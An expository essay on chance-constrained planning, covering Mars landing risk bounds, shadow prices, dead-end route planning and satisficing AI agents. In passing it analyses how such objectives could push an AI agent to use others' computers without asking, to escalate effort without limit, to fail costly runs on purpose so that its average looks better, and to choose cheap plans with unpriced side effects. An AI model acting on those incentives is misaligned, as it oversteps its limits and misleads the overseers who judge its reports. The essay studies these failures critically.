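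NASA already used required probabilities for landings. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. The rovers were nearly identical, so the thresholds probably reflect not only how bad it would be to lose one but also how safe a landing each site allowed.

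The simulated spacecraft corrects its landing point three times during descent. The first correction can move the point by up to 3,000 metres, with an error of about 500 metres at three standard deviations. The second can move it by up to 20 metres and the third by up to 6, with much smaller errors. The map covers a real two-kilometre square of Mars at a resolution of one metre, giving four million possible landing points. Landing on a rock or a steep slope counts as a crash. After a safe landing, the cost is the length of the shortest drive that visits a set number of science targets.

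### Turning the requirement into a price

The standard way to plan a sequence of decisions is dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. At each stage, the planner needs only the current situation and the expected cost from there on. This information is not enough when the overall probability of failure is bounded, because the risk the planner can take in one situation depends on the risk it would have taken in other situations that could have arisen instead.

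Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, attribute the difficulty to the shape of the penalty. A strict requirement is equivalent to a penalty of zero for plans that meet it and infinity for plans that don't. Ordinary dynamic programming can handle a penalty that rises linearly with the probability of failure, but probably no other kind. Wang and Gros can handle the strict requirement exactly, but only if the planner also tracks the probability of every state the system might have reached at each step, which makes the problem far larger.

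Ono and colleagues use the straight line. They first replace the crash probability with a slightly cautious sum over time steps, using Boole's inequality as the p-Sulu Planner does. Then they add a price λ times the probability of failure, r = 1 − p, to the cost:

L(plan, λ) = cost(plan) + λ × r(plan)

Mathematicians call this sum the Lagrangian. Dynamic programming can find the plan that minimizes it for any fixed λ, and the planner then adjusts λ until the resulting plan meets the bound.

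The search for λ is easy because raising the price never leads to a riskier plan. Suppose that plan X is best at a price λ₁ and plan Y is best at a higher price λ₂. Then

cost(X) + λ₁r(X) ≤ cost(Y) + λ₁r(Y)

cost(Y) + λ₂r(Y) ≤ cost(X) + λ₂r(X)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the costs leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(r(Y) − r(X)) ≤ 0, so Y is no riskier than X. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

1. Set λ to zero and find the cheapest plan. If it meets the bound, stop, because the constraint isn't binding.
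2. Ignore the cost and find the safest plan. If even that plan breaks the bound, report that the problem has no solution.
3. Otherwise, take one price that is too low and another that is high enough, and keep narrowing the interval between them.
4. When the interval is small enough, return the plan for the higher price, which meets the bound.

The search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. If the plan it finds has a failure probability of exactly Δ, no acceptable plan has a lower cost, because such a plan would also have had a lower Lagrangian and the planner would have chosen it. If the failure probability r is below Δ, an acceptable plan with a lower cost may exist, but the difference in cost is at most λ(Δ − r).

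The final λ is the shadow price of the requirement. A priced agent that values success at λ picks the same plan, because maximizing λp − cost is equivalent to minimizing the Lagrangian.

For plans A to D, the price at which a priced agent switches from one plan to the next is the added cost divided by the added probability of success. Plan B costs 3 more than A and adds 0.15 to the probability, so B is worth choosing once the price reaches 3/0.15, or 20. Plan C costs another 15 and adds 0.04, so it becomes worthwhile at 375.

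| Price of success | Plan that a priced agent picks |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | A |
| 20 to 375 | B |
| 375 to about 101 million | C |
| Above about 101 million | D |

A user who requires a success probability of 0.95 gets plan B, the same plan as a user who values success at between 20 and 375. If the first user actually values success at 1,000, then 0.95 was the wrong requirement to set.

### A crash worth 725 metres of driving

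Ono and colleagues ran the Mars landing with three risk bounds.

| Risk bound (Δ) | Price of a crash (λ) | Probability of a crash | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

With the 1% bound, the spacecraft aims near a science target that requires a short drive but has many obstacles around it. Tightening the bound moves the aim point near a different target with fewer obstacles, which makes the drive about 7 metres (1%) longer and a crash about 60 times less likely.

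I can't imagine a mission manager refusing that trade, but the planner with the 1% bound rejects it. It treats a crash as equivalent to 725 metres of driving. Even that figure overstates the weight it gives a crash, because a crashed rover doesn't drive, so the 725 metres replaces a drive of about 640 metres instead of being added to it.

The published costs don't quite match the paper's graph of risk against price. They differ by 7.01 metres for 0.974 percentage points of risk, or 720 metres per crash, so the planner should already have chosen the clearer site at a price of 725. The graph shows the switch near 800. The figures agree if the published costs already have the term λ(Δ − r) subtracted, because the clearer site then adds 7.6 metres to the drive and the switch comes at about 780. The lesson is the same, since 780 metres of driving is an equally absurd value for a Mars rover.

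A bound of 1% sounds strict, so the user may not notice that it implies such a low price. A user who had to state the price first would surely have chosen one far above 800 metres, and would have got the clearer site. A price alone doesn't guarantee any limit on the probability of failure, but the user can keep the bound and also check the price it implies. The planner already computes λ, so it can report the price with the plan, and the user can tighten the bound if the price looks too low.

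Reporting λ doesn't help with anything the cost omits. In a related test, the planner also chose the trajectory for a landing on the Moon. Some slow trajectories arrive at a steeper angle, which makes the landing point more predictable. The expected drive was 676.5 metres when the trip was limited to 10 days and 648.5 metres when it was limited to 100. Travel time was limited but wasn't part of the cost, so the planner could add up to 90 days to the trip to shorten the expected drive by 28 metres.

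### Where the price and the requirement lead to different plans

No value of λ in the Mars test gives a crash probability of 0.1%, because the best aim point jumps from one site to the other as λ passes about 800, and the crash probability drops from around 1% to 0.016%. With a bound of 0.1%, the planner therefore returns a plan with about a sixth of the crash probability the user allowed. A riskier plan that still met the bound could have shortened the drive by at most 801 × (0.001 − 0.00016), or 0.67 metres.

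A jump can skip plans that a success-constrained agent would choose. Suppose the earlier list also contains a plan with a success probability of 0.97 and a cost of 14. An agent that requires 0.97 picks this plan, because the only other plans that qualify cost 20 or more, but a priced agent never picks it. At a price of 375, plans B and C both score 351.25 and the new plan scores 349.75. B beats the new plan at lower prices, and C beats it at higher prices.

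The best any price can achieve here is a point halfway between B and C, with a success probability of 0.97 and a cost of 12.5. The difference between 14 and 12.5 is the duality gap. An agent can close the gap by tossing a fair coin to choose between B and C, which gives it a 0.97 probability of success at an expected cost of 12.5.

Control theorists call such a lottery a mixed policy. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), the controller picks one complete policy at random before it starts, then follows it throughout. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses mixtures to prove that the duality gap is zero. Mixing two policies can achieve any combination of cost and risk on the straight line between them, so the curve of least cost against risk can't bulge above that line. *Deterministic Policy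 Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap is also zero for policies that don't randomize, provided that no single outcome has a positive probability. Roughly speaking, the agent can then use irrelevant details of its surroundings in place of a random draw.

The user may not want the lottery, though. To use the whole 0.1% allowance on Mars, the planner would aim for the rougher site with a probability of about 9% and for the clearer one otherwise. This would save well under a metre of driving on average. If the rougher site were drawn, the mission would face a crash risk of nearly 1%, and the engineers would know it before the landing.

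Without mixtures, the price method often misses the best plan, though not by much. Ono and colleagues compared it with a search of all four million aims in a simplified landing with a single correction. It found the best plan in 24 of 100 runs, and in the other 76 its plan cost more, always by less than the calculated limit.

### Spending more when the task is hard

In the examples so far, some fixed price gives the same plan as the probability requirement. But the right price depends on the task, so an agent that faces many tasks will behave very differently under a fixed price than under a probability requirement.

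Suppose an agent has to commit its effort before it finds out whether the task has succeeded, and that effort e succeeds with probability

p = 1 − exp(−e/k)

Here k measures difficulty, and an effort of k gives a 63% probability of success. To reach p\*, the agent needs

e = k × ln(1/(1 − p\*))

For a requirement of 0.95, this is k × ln 20, or about 3k. At that point, each extra unit of effort adds 0.05/k to the success probability, so the shadow price is k/0.05, or 20k.

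A priced agent that values success at V keeps adding effort until one more unit adds only 1/V to the probability, which happens at e = k × ln(V/k). If k is greater than V, even the first unit adds less than 1/V, so the agent doesn't try. The table compares the two agents with V set at 2,000, so that they choose the same effort when k is 100.

| Difficulty (k) | Effort with 0.95 required | Shadow price | Effort at a fixed price of 2,000 | Success probability at the fixed price |
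|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 200 | 53 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 300 | 2,000 | 300 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2,996 | 20,000 | 693 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 5,991 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 20 million | 0 | 0 |

The success-constrained agent spends less than the priced agent on easy tasks, because it stops at a 0.95 probability of success. But its spending has no limit as tasks get harder, whereas the priced agent never spends more than about 37% of its price.

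Real agents seldom know k in advance, and a failed attempt is evidence that the task is harder than it seemed. That evidence gives the priced agent a reason to stop, but a success-constrained agent that reapplies the 0.95 requirement after each failure will plan a bigger attempt each time.

People sometimes want this persistence. Customers of a heating-oil company don't want it to give up when the winter is severe. But most errands people might give an AI agent have limited value, and a user who asks for a 95% chance of finding a cheap flight is assuming an ordinary level of difficulty. If the task turns out to be ten thousand times harder, the agent must use ten thousand times as many resources to meet the requirement.

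The shadow price also shows how strong the agent's incentive is to take shortcuts that its cost doesn't count. At a k of 1,000,000, a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the success probability is worth about 200,000 units of effort to the agent. On a hard task, using someone else's computers without asking would be the obvious way to keep the counted cost down, though it might look pointless on an easy one.

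The usual remedy is a cap on the cost. With a cap of 1,000, the agent can reach 0.95 only if k is at most 334, so the user also has to decide what it should do with harder tasks. If the agent maximizes its success probability within the cap, it uses the full 1,000 even when k is 1,000,000 and the probability of success is 0.1%. If it stops and reports the problem instead, it turns down a task with k = 340, although it could succeed with probability 0.947 within the cap. I'd still choose stopping and reporting for most purposes, since a user who learns that the task costs more than expected can raise the cap.

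The user could also reward the agent at a fixed rate V for success probability, but only up to p\*. The agent then maximizes V × min(p, p\*) − cost. For each task in the table, it would spend the smaller of the two efforts, so it would stop early on easy tasks and give up on hopeless ones. The user loses the guarantee of 0.95, but no cap could have preserved it.

Both remedies limit only the cost that is counted. Near the cap, they also give the agent a new reason to make optimistic estimates. If k is really 340 and the agent estimates it at 330, the task appears to meet the requirement and the agent goes ahead.

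### When no plan is good enough

Some probability requirements cannot be met by any plan. Given one of these, the price method alone would raise λ forever, so the Mars planner first checks the probability of success that the safest possible plan can achieve. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, an earlier version of the Mars study, likewise declare the problem infeasible if no landing target meets the threshold. They wanted to compare mission designs, such as one with more fuel for steering and one with a rover that copes better with rocks. An infeasible result was useful to them because the designers could still change the spacecraft.

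When a task can't be done with the required probability of success, shrinking it is often better than refusing it. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) plans the route of a solar-powered rover that has to visit a list of sites near the Moon's south pole and end up somewhere sunny enough to survive. Random faults stop the rover for ten hours at a time, and a fault in the dark can drain its battery. A planner that ignored this risk produced a route with a failure probability of up to 23%. The paper's planner limits that probability to 2%. If it can't find an acceptable route through every site, it drops the last site from the list until it can. If even heading straight for safety is too risky from the start, it reports that the problem is infeasible.

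In 10,000 simulated trips, the rover visited an average of 2.77 of its five sites and failed 1.5% of the time. The algorithm from the Mars study averaged 2.79 sites and failed 0.8% of the time, but took two hours to compute its policy instead of half an hour. If a fault leaves the rover with no acceptable route to another site, it skips the remaining sites and maximizes its chance of reaching safety. Maximizing is sensible here because the rover's only remaining goal is to end its trip somewhere safe.

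A newer method maximizes the chance of completing the task itself. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Their example is a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting anyone and should use as little battery as possible. Wherever the required probability is achievable, the agent minimizes cost. Everywhere else, the formula omits cost and the agent maximizes its probability of success.

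This makes sense for a warehouse vehicle, which can't do much besides drive. But a more capable agent would act like the enchanted broom from *Fantasia* when it couldn't meet the requirement. If it needed a 0.95 probability of success and could reach 0.951, it would look for the lowest-cost way to reach 0.95. If the task became slightly harder and it could reach at most 0.949, it would accept any cost to go from 0.948 to 0.949.

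### How learning systems find the price

The Mars planner had a complete model of the landing. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error, has to find λ while it is still learning how to act. Primal-dual methods, a common approach, alternate between two steps. The first improves the policy at the current price. The second compares the measured failure rate with the bound and changes the price accordingly:

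new λ = λ + step size × (failure rate − Δ)

The price λ can't go below zero. If the agent fails 3% of the time under a bound of 1%, a step size of 1,000 raises λ by 20. When the failure rate drops below the bound, λ falls and the agent goes back to reducing costs. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) extends this kind of search to systems that change continuously instead of in discrete steps.

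The method depends on the duality gap being small, but uncertainty about the model can create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes that ordinary constrained problems have no gap under certain regularity conditions, but shows that there may be one when the agent has to satisfy its constraints under a range of possible models. There may therefore be no price that leads an agent that is cautious about its own model to the right policy.

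Training can also turn a success-constrained agent into a priced one. If the requirement applies to the average over all training tasks, the agent learns to act on each task as though success were worth the final λ. Suppose half the tasks have a k of 10 and half have a k of 1,000. A price of 10,100 gives an average success probability of 0.95, with 0.999 on the easy tasks and 0.90 on the hard ones. If the agent later meets a task with a k of 20,000, and what it learned carries over, it won't try. If the requirement had applied to each task separately during training, the agent would have spent about 60,000 on that task.

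A single price also works badly when the agent has to succeed from many different starting points, because the shadow price is higher at the difficult ones. This is probably part of why weighted sums of goals and costs do poorly in practice. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) presents a method that handles the goal and the cost without adding them together. It reached goals about as often as existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. The method assumes that actions have predictable results, and Pan and colleagues extended it to actions with random results.

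Unlike the optimized flight paths, the agents that Pan and colleagues trained succeeded much more often than required. With a required success probability of only 0.5, a simulated hopping robot reached its goal 94% of the time and a robot in a navigation task did so 78% of the time. When the update that lowers cost conflicts with the update that improves success, the training method removes the conflicting part of each, so success keeps improving even after the agent has met the requirement.

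Pan and colleagues then varied the required probability of success for the hopping robot, whose movements included 10% random noise. When the requirement was zero, the robot barely moved, and the cost was close to zero. Between 0.1 and 0.7, it reached the goal reliably at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, the success rate hardly improved, but the cost rose so sharply that they plotted it on a logarithmic scale.

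## Routes with fatal dead ends and which costs to count

The Mars planner counted no driving for a rover that crashed. This barely affected the result because crashes were rare. On a dangerous route, however, an early failure can have a much lower cost than a success, so a planner that minimizes average cost may choose the route partly because it often fails.

In route planning, a dead end is a situation from which no plan can reach the goal, for example after a drone has crashed. The standard model of route planning under uncertainty, the stochastic shortest path problem, minimizes expected cost and assumes that at least one plan is certain to reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld explain in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* why the model fails without that assumption. If costs keep accumulating in a dead end, every plan that might fail has an infinite expected cost, so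 expected cost can't be used to rank these plans. If costs stop there, the expected cost is finite, but a plan can lower it by failing early.

### Three ways to average the cost

*Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) proposes a planner that minimizes the average cost of successful runs only. Its argument begins with two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. The risky route reaches it with probability 0.4, at a cost of 25, and otherwise hits a dead end at a cost of only 5.

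| Costs included in the average | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 | 13 |
| All runs, plus a penalty of 10 for each failure | 20 | 19 |
| Successful runs only | 20 | 25 |

The 19 comes from 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10). The risky route fails more often than it succeeds, and costs more when it succeeds. A planner that uses either of the first two averages still chooses it.

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives a more extreme example, in which one action earns a small reward but usually leads to a dead end. The plan with the lowest expected cost takes that action and fails 95% of the time, although another plan succeeds 95% of the time.

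A higher penalty can correct the choice. For the two routes above, any penalty over about 11.67 gives the safe one the lower expected cost. But the penalty needed depends on the map, and a planner can choose either route when the penalty is near the critical value. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 3 and always succeeds, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so minimizing expected cost does not favor the action that always succeeds.

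A penalty makes sense when it measures a real loss. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who has to fly to a concert and can either hire a jet or risk a cheap connection. Missing the concert wastes the price of the ticket, so that price is the penalty. For climbing Everest, where failure may mean death, they consider an infinite penalty more natural. Newer methods still use penalties. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) builds a finite one into an algorithm that learns routes by trial and error.

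### Why a success requirement isn't enough

If the required success probability p\* is above 0.4, a planner can't always take the risky route, but it can still take it some of the time if it may choose between the routes at random. If p\* is 0.95, for example, it can take the risky route on one trip in twelve, which gives a success probability of 11/12 + 0.4/12, or exactly 0.95. With the penalty of 10, this lowers the expected cost from 20 to 19.92. If p\* is 0.5, the planner takes the risky route on five trips in six.

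The requirement limits how often the planner can fail, but each failure still lowers the cost that the planner minimizes. Roche and colleagues make this criticism of chance-constrained route planners, which typically stop counting costs when a run fails. Raising the penalty for failure removes this advantage, but a high enough penalty makes the planner maximize the probability of success regardless of p\*.

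### Success first, cost second

One response to this problem is to give success absolute priority. Teichteil-Königsbuch's planner finds the plans most likely to succeed, then picks the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. The planner in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) also puts success first, but then minimizes the expected cost of all runs, including the cost of reaching a dead end.

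The two rules can disagree. Suppose two plans both succeed with probability 0.9, the highest possible. The first costs 20 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, perhaps because the drone searches until its battery runs out. The second costs 21 when it succeeds and 5 when it fails. Teichteil-Königsbuch's rule selects the first plan because it costs 1 less when it succeeds. The rule that counts all runs selects the second because its expected cost is 19.4, compared with 28 for the first.

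Neither rule accepts a lower chance of success just because failures cost little, but both accept any cost for a slightly better chance, because they compare costs only to break ties. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that the extra cost can be arbitrarily large and the gain in probability arbitrarily small. In one of their examples, a success-first planner prefers a 0.90 chance of success at a cost of 1,000 to a 0.89 chance at a cost of 1. In another, a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall walks 10,000 metres to a bridge instead of swimming from a point upstream where the risk is already small.

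### Minimizing the cost of successful runs

The alternative from Roche and colleagues keeps the user's p\* and changes the cost:

minimize E[cost | success], subject to p ≥ p\*

They argue that a crashed drone's flight time has no value to the operator. If a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire, and the operator cares only about how quickly the other drones arrive and how often drones fail. Otsubo (2024) had posed the same problem in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, along with a version that also counts the costs of failed runs.

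The new objective is hard to minimize because it is the ratio of the expected cost, with failed runs counted as zero, to p. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess, m, for the average cost of successful runs. It scores each successful run as its cost C minus m and each failed run as 0, then finds the acceptable plan with the lowest expected score. If that score is below zero, the plan's average cost is lower than m, so the algorithm replaces m with that average and repeats the search. It stops when the lowest expected score is zero.

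To enforce the requirement, the algorithm adds a price λ on success, much as the Mars planner did. A run that succeeds at a total cost of C then scores

C − K, where K = m + λ

and a failed run still scores 0. Lower scores are better, so a cheap success is worth more than an expensive one.

This is why the best plan depends on the cost already incurred. Roche and colleagues prove this with a choice that we can picture as a drone trying to land. A careful approach takes 5 minutes and succeeds one time in ten. If it fails, the drone circles and can try again. A fast approach takes 1 minute and succeeds six times in ten, but if it fails, the drone crashes.

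Suppose K is 100, and let R be 100 minus the minutes already spent. Going fast now has an expected score of −0.6(R − 1). Making one more careful attempt, then going fast if it fails, has an expected score of −0.1(R − 5) − 0.54(R − 6), which is lower only while R is above 78.5. The drone therefore makes up to five careful attempts and, if they all fail, goes fast after 25 minutes. It lands safely with probability 0.764, and its successful landings take 19.5 minutes on average. If it instead chose between the approaches with the same probabilities at every attempt, successful landings would take 21.6 minutes on average for the same success probability.

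The planner may also have to combine two plans to meet the requirement exactly. Four careful attempts before the gamble give a success probability of 0.738, and five give 0.764. For a p\* of 0.75, the planner picks one of these plans at random before take-off, with probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47. Roche and colleagues prove that mixing two plans is always enough if costs are positive whole numbers and the operator sets a budget for each run. The planner treats any run that would exceed the budget as a failure.

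### Flat tyres and a waterfall

Roche and colleagues tested the method on two standard problems. In Triangle Tireworld, a car crosses a triangular grid and may get a flat tyre after each move, with probability 0.3 in most of the tests. A flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. The route along the border is longer but has spare tyres, while the interior has few or none. The River problem is a grid version of Freire and Delgado's crossing, in which the current may carry a swimmer towards the waterfall.

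They compared the method with Teichteil-Königsbuch's success-first planner and with a planner that minimizes the cost of all runs plus a penalty, subject to the same p\*. They ran the second planner with four penalties, from 1 to 1,000, and kept its best result for each p\*. The table gives the reduction in the average cost of successful runs, relative to the success-first planner, across 20 evenly spaced values of p\*.

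| Problem | Average reduction with a penalty | Average reduction with the new method | Largest reduction with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, 9 versions | 0–7% | 10–23% | 28–60% |
| River, 7 versions | 0–40% | 23–50% | 45–61% |

The new method had the larger average reduction in every version and solved each one in under five seconds. Roche and colleagues acknowledge that neither rival method was designed to minimize this cost, but say that no earlier planner was either.

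The size of the gains depends heavily on the range of success probabilities required. In the one Tireworld version described in detail, the success-first planner's average cost was 47.1. When the required success probability was 0.02, the new method reduced this to 28.4, a 40% reduction and its largest for that version. A car that follows this plan gets stranded 98 times in 100. Few operators would accept that, but the averages in the table give such requirements the same weight as strict ones.

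In the same version, a penalty can override the requirement. With a penalty of 100, the car always reached the goal, whatever p\* was. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94% of the time even when the user required only 15%. The new method's success probability stayed close to p\* throughout, so the operator gets the requested level of risk but almost no extra safety, as with the flight planner that used up its whole risk bound.

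### Giving up on expensive runs

Under the scoring rule, where lower scores are better, a successful run that costs more than K has a positive score and a failed run scores 0. Once a run's cost passes K, the planner therefore gets a better score by failing than by succeeding.

Suppose a delivery drone takes 10 minutes on nine trips in ten and 50 minutes on the tenth, when it meets a headwind. It can complete every trip, but it can also deliberately fail any trip, for instance by circling until it exceeds its budget.

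| Required success probability | Headwind trips abandoned | Average time of successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 14.0 minutes |
| 0.95 | half | 12.1 minutes |
| 0.90 | all | 10.0 minutes |

The average falls by almost 30%, although no trip has become faster. The planner lowers it by removing the slow trips, much as a hospital could shorten its average operation by turning away patients with complicated cases.

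The planner has room for deliberate failures only when p\* is below the highest success probability the drone could achieve. If storms bring down 5% of drones whatever the planner does, a p\* of 0.95 leaves no such room. If a sturdier model loses only 1% to storms, the planner can deliberately fail about another 4% of trips, and failing the headwind trips lowers the average cost most. So with a better drone, as many deliveries can fail as before, but with the failures concentrated among customers who live upwind.

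The cost K above which the planner abandons a run depends on whether the requirement is binding. When p\* is 0.95, it is binding, and K is 50 minutes, the sum of the 12.1-minute average for successful trips and 37.9 minutes added by the requirement. The planner is then indifferent about the 50-minute trips, so it can abandon exactly half of them. When p\* is below 0.90, the requirement isn't binding, λ is zero, and K equals the average. The planner would then rather abandon any trip that will take longer than the average successful one.

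The published experiments measure success probabilities and average costs, so we can't tell from them which failures were deliberate and which were accidental. Both problems allow deliberate failure, though, since an agent on the river bank can walk back and forth until it runs out of budget.

An operator who accepts a 5% risk of a crash is presumably thinking of accidents, though a defender of the method could say that the operator agreed to that failure rate and has no complaint about which 5% of flights fail. The planner with a perfect forecast and a total constraint similarly abandoned its hard case, but doing so saved money. Here the drone may spend its entire budget on a flight that fails, because the average leaves that spending out.

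The rule also counts cost already incurred, which can lead to strange decisions. Suppose K is 50 and a drone has flown for 45 minutes, with 6 to go. Finishing would bring the total to 51, so the planner gives up. Under the rule that Kolobov and colleagues propose, a planner with a penalty of 50 gives up only if the expected remaining cost is 50 or more, so it would finish this delivery.

Freire and Delgado instead propose giving each run a utility that falls as its cost rises, plus a fixed bonus if it succeeds. If the bonus is larger than the range of the cost-based part, any success is better than any failure, whatever its cost, so the planner never has a reason to fail on purpose. It can still accept a lower chance of success to reduce cost, within limits. For example, when the bonus equals the range, only a plan that succeeds at least half the time can beat one that is certain to succeed.

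Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, study a version in which the cost part shrinks exponentially. They prove that once a run's cost passes a certain threshold, the best plan puts success first. If the cost part is e^(−0.1C), with C in minutes, utility falls by 0.23 between 10 and 20 minutes but by only 0.004 between 50 and 60. After 50 minutes, with a bonus of at least 1, a gain of half a percentage point in success probability justifies another ten minutes. This planner would certainly finish the delivery, but it gives less weight to further cost as its total cost rises.

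Of the three, the penalty rule handles a run in progress best, because it weighs what finishing will cost against what failing will cost. Its weakness is that someone has to set the cost of failing. The bonus is hard to set too, because it doesn't translate directly into a success probability. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) addresses this with a formula for a bonus large enough to guarantee the user's p\*.

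### The harm that failed runs do

An average over successful runs leaves out what happens in the failed ones. Otsubo measured the effect with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal quickly, with at most a 5% probability of hitting two obstacles or the surrounding wall. Success-first planners took a long detour that averaged 19.3 time steps and led to about ten collisions in 100,000 runs. Allowing the 5% collision risk cut the average to about 16.1 steps but raised collisions to about 3,000.

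Otsubo then raised the cost of hitting the wall from 1 to 100 and left the cost of hitting an obstacle at 1.

| Costs that the planner counts | Wall collisions | Obstacle collisions | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 264 | 2,692 | 16.09 |
| All runs | 0 | 3,083 | 16.28 |

The planner that counted all runs stopped hitting the wall, and its successful runs took about 1% longer. The planner that counted only successful runs kept hitting the wall about as often as before, because runs that end there don't affect its average. If the wall were a crowd of people, only the required success probability would limit how often this second planner hit them, and hitting a crowd would count the same toward that requirement as ending up in an empty field.

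A crashed drone's flight time also matters when the operator has to keep sending drones until one arrives, because every failed flight adds to the cost and the delay. On the risky route from the first example, the operator would on average lose 1.5 drones and incur a total cost of 32.5 for each arrival, compared with no lost drones and a cost of 20 on the safe route.

Counting all runs and giving each failure a penalty equal to the harm it does would deal with both the wall and the lost drones, and would favour the safe route whenever a lost drone is worth more than 11.67. The requirement would still be useful as a limit in case the estimate of harm is too low. Roche and colleagues wanted to spare operators from having to tune a penalty by trial and error, which is reasonable when the penalty has no meaning outside the algorithm. But a drone, or whatever it lands on, has a real price that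 an operator can at least try to estimate.

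## Painting one car with the least effort

A drone operator can list most of what a crash might damage, but nobody can write such a list for an AI agent that might act in almost any way. Some people have therefore suggested using effort as the cost, because any alarming plan ought to require a lot of it. In the usual thought experiment, from Arbital, someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink and wants it to stop once the car is painted.

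### From the surest plan to the easiest

An AI that maximizes the probability that at least one car is pink behaves like the enchanted broom, because painting another car always slightly raises that probability. More generally, according to Arbital, an AI has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe if, for every plan, it prefers another plan that uses one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule).

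A rule that accepts any plan with a success probability of at least 0.95 breaks this sequence, because a plan at 0.99 is no more acceptable than one at 0.95. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded region of space, with limited time and effort. The 0.95 rule appears to meet this definition. But it permits restraint without requiring it, since plan D, at a cost of a million, also passes. Every process inside the AI would also have to be bounded, because one that tried to make its memory use as efficient as possible would bring the problem back.

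In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine telling a clever satisficer to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a probability of 99.9%. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would probably meet this requirement.

In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that people expect more from a satisficer than its definition provides. They picture an agent that makes the least effort needed and disturbs the world no more than it must. If they want those properties, they have to specify them. A reader's comment below the post proposed a formula:

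minimize n(x), subject to u(x) > u₀

Here x is a plan, u(x) measures how well the plan achieves the goal, u₀ is the level that counts as good enough, and n(x) measures effort and harm to others. If u is the probability of success, the agent is success-constrained.

The commenter imagined the agent considering plans in ascending order of n. To get the right amount of light in a room, it would adjust the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun, and it would almost certainly never consider destroying the sun. The order would only have to be roughly right, so the agent wouldn't need to find the exact minimum.

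Language models can already do something similar, since many have a setting for reasoning effort that changes how much computation they put into a task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four sets of problems. They started each task at the lowest setting and raised it only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and for most of the proprietary models it cost less. But the method depends on a trustworthy check, and an agent that has to decide in advance whether a plan is 95% likely to work has only its own estimate.

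### A plan that is easier because it is careless

Minimizing effort rules out tiling the galaxy with pink cars. It doesn't rule out harm that takes no effort. Add a fifth plan to the four from the start:

| Plan | Success probability (p) | Counted cost | Harm that the cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2 | none |
| B | 0.95 | 5 | none |
| C | 0.99 | 20 | none |
| D | 0.9999 | 1,000,000 | none |
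| E | 0.96 | 4.9 | serious |

Plan B might be to paint the car in a ventilated booth, and plan E might be to spray it in the street with an industrial machine. The machine covers the car faster and more reliably, but the fumes make the neighbors ill.

A success-constrained agent with a required probability of 0.95 picks E, which qualifies and costs 0.1 less than B. Switching to a priced agent doesn't help. If success is worth λ, the difference between the scores of E and B is

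(0.96λ − 4.9) − (0.95λ − 5) = 0.01λ + 0.1

This is positive at any price, so no priced agent picks B. A priced agent choosing among all five plans picks E at any price between about 18 and 503. An agent that maximizes its probability of success with a budget of 5 also picks E. The three designs differ in how they trade success against cost, but E is better than B on both.

Another comment on Armstrong's post pointed out that the appeal to effort assumes that interfering with the outside world takes effort. If "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" take about the same effort, a satisficer may choose whichever it finds first. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he wanted to penalize such side effects directly.

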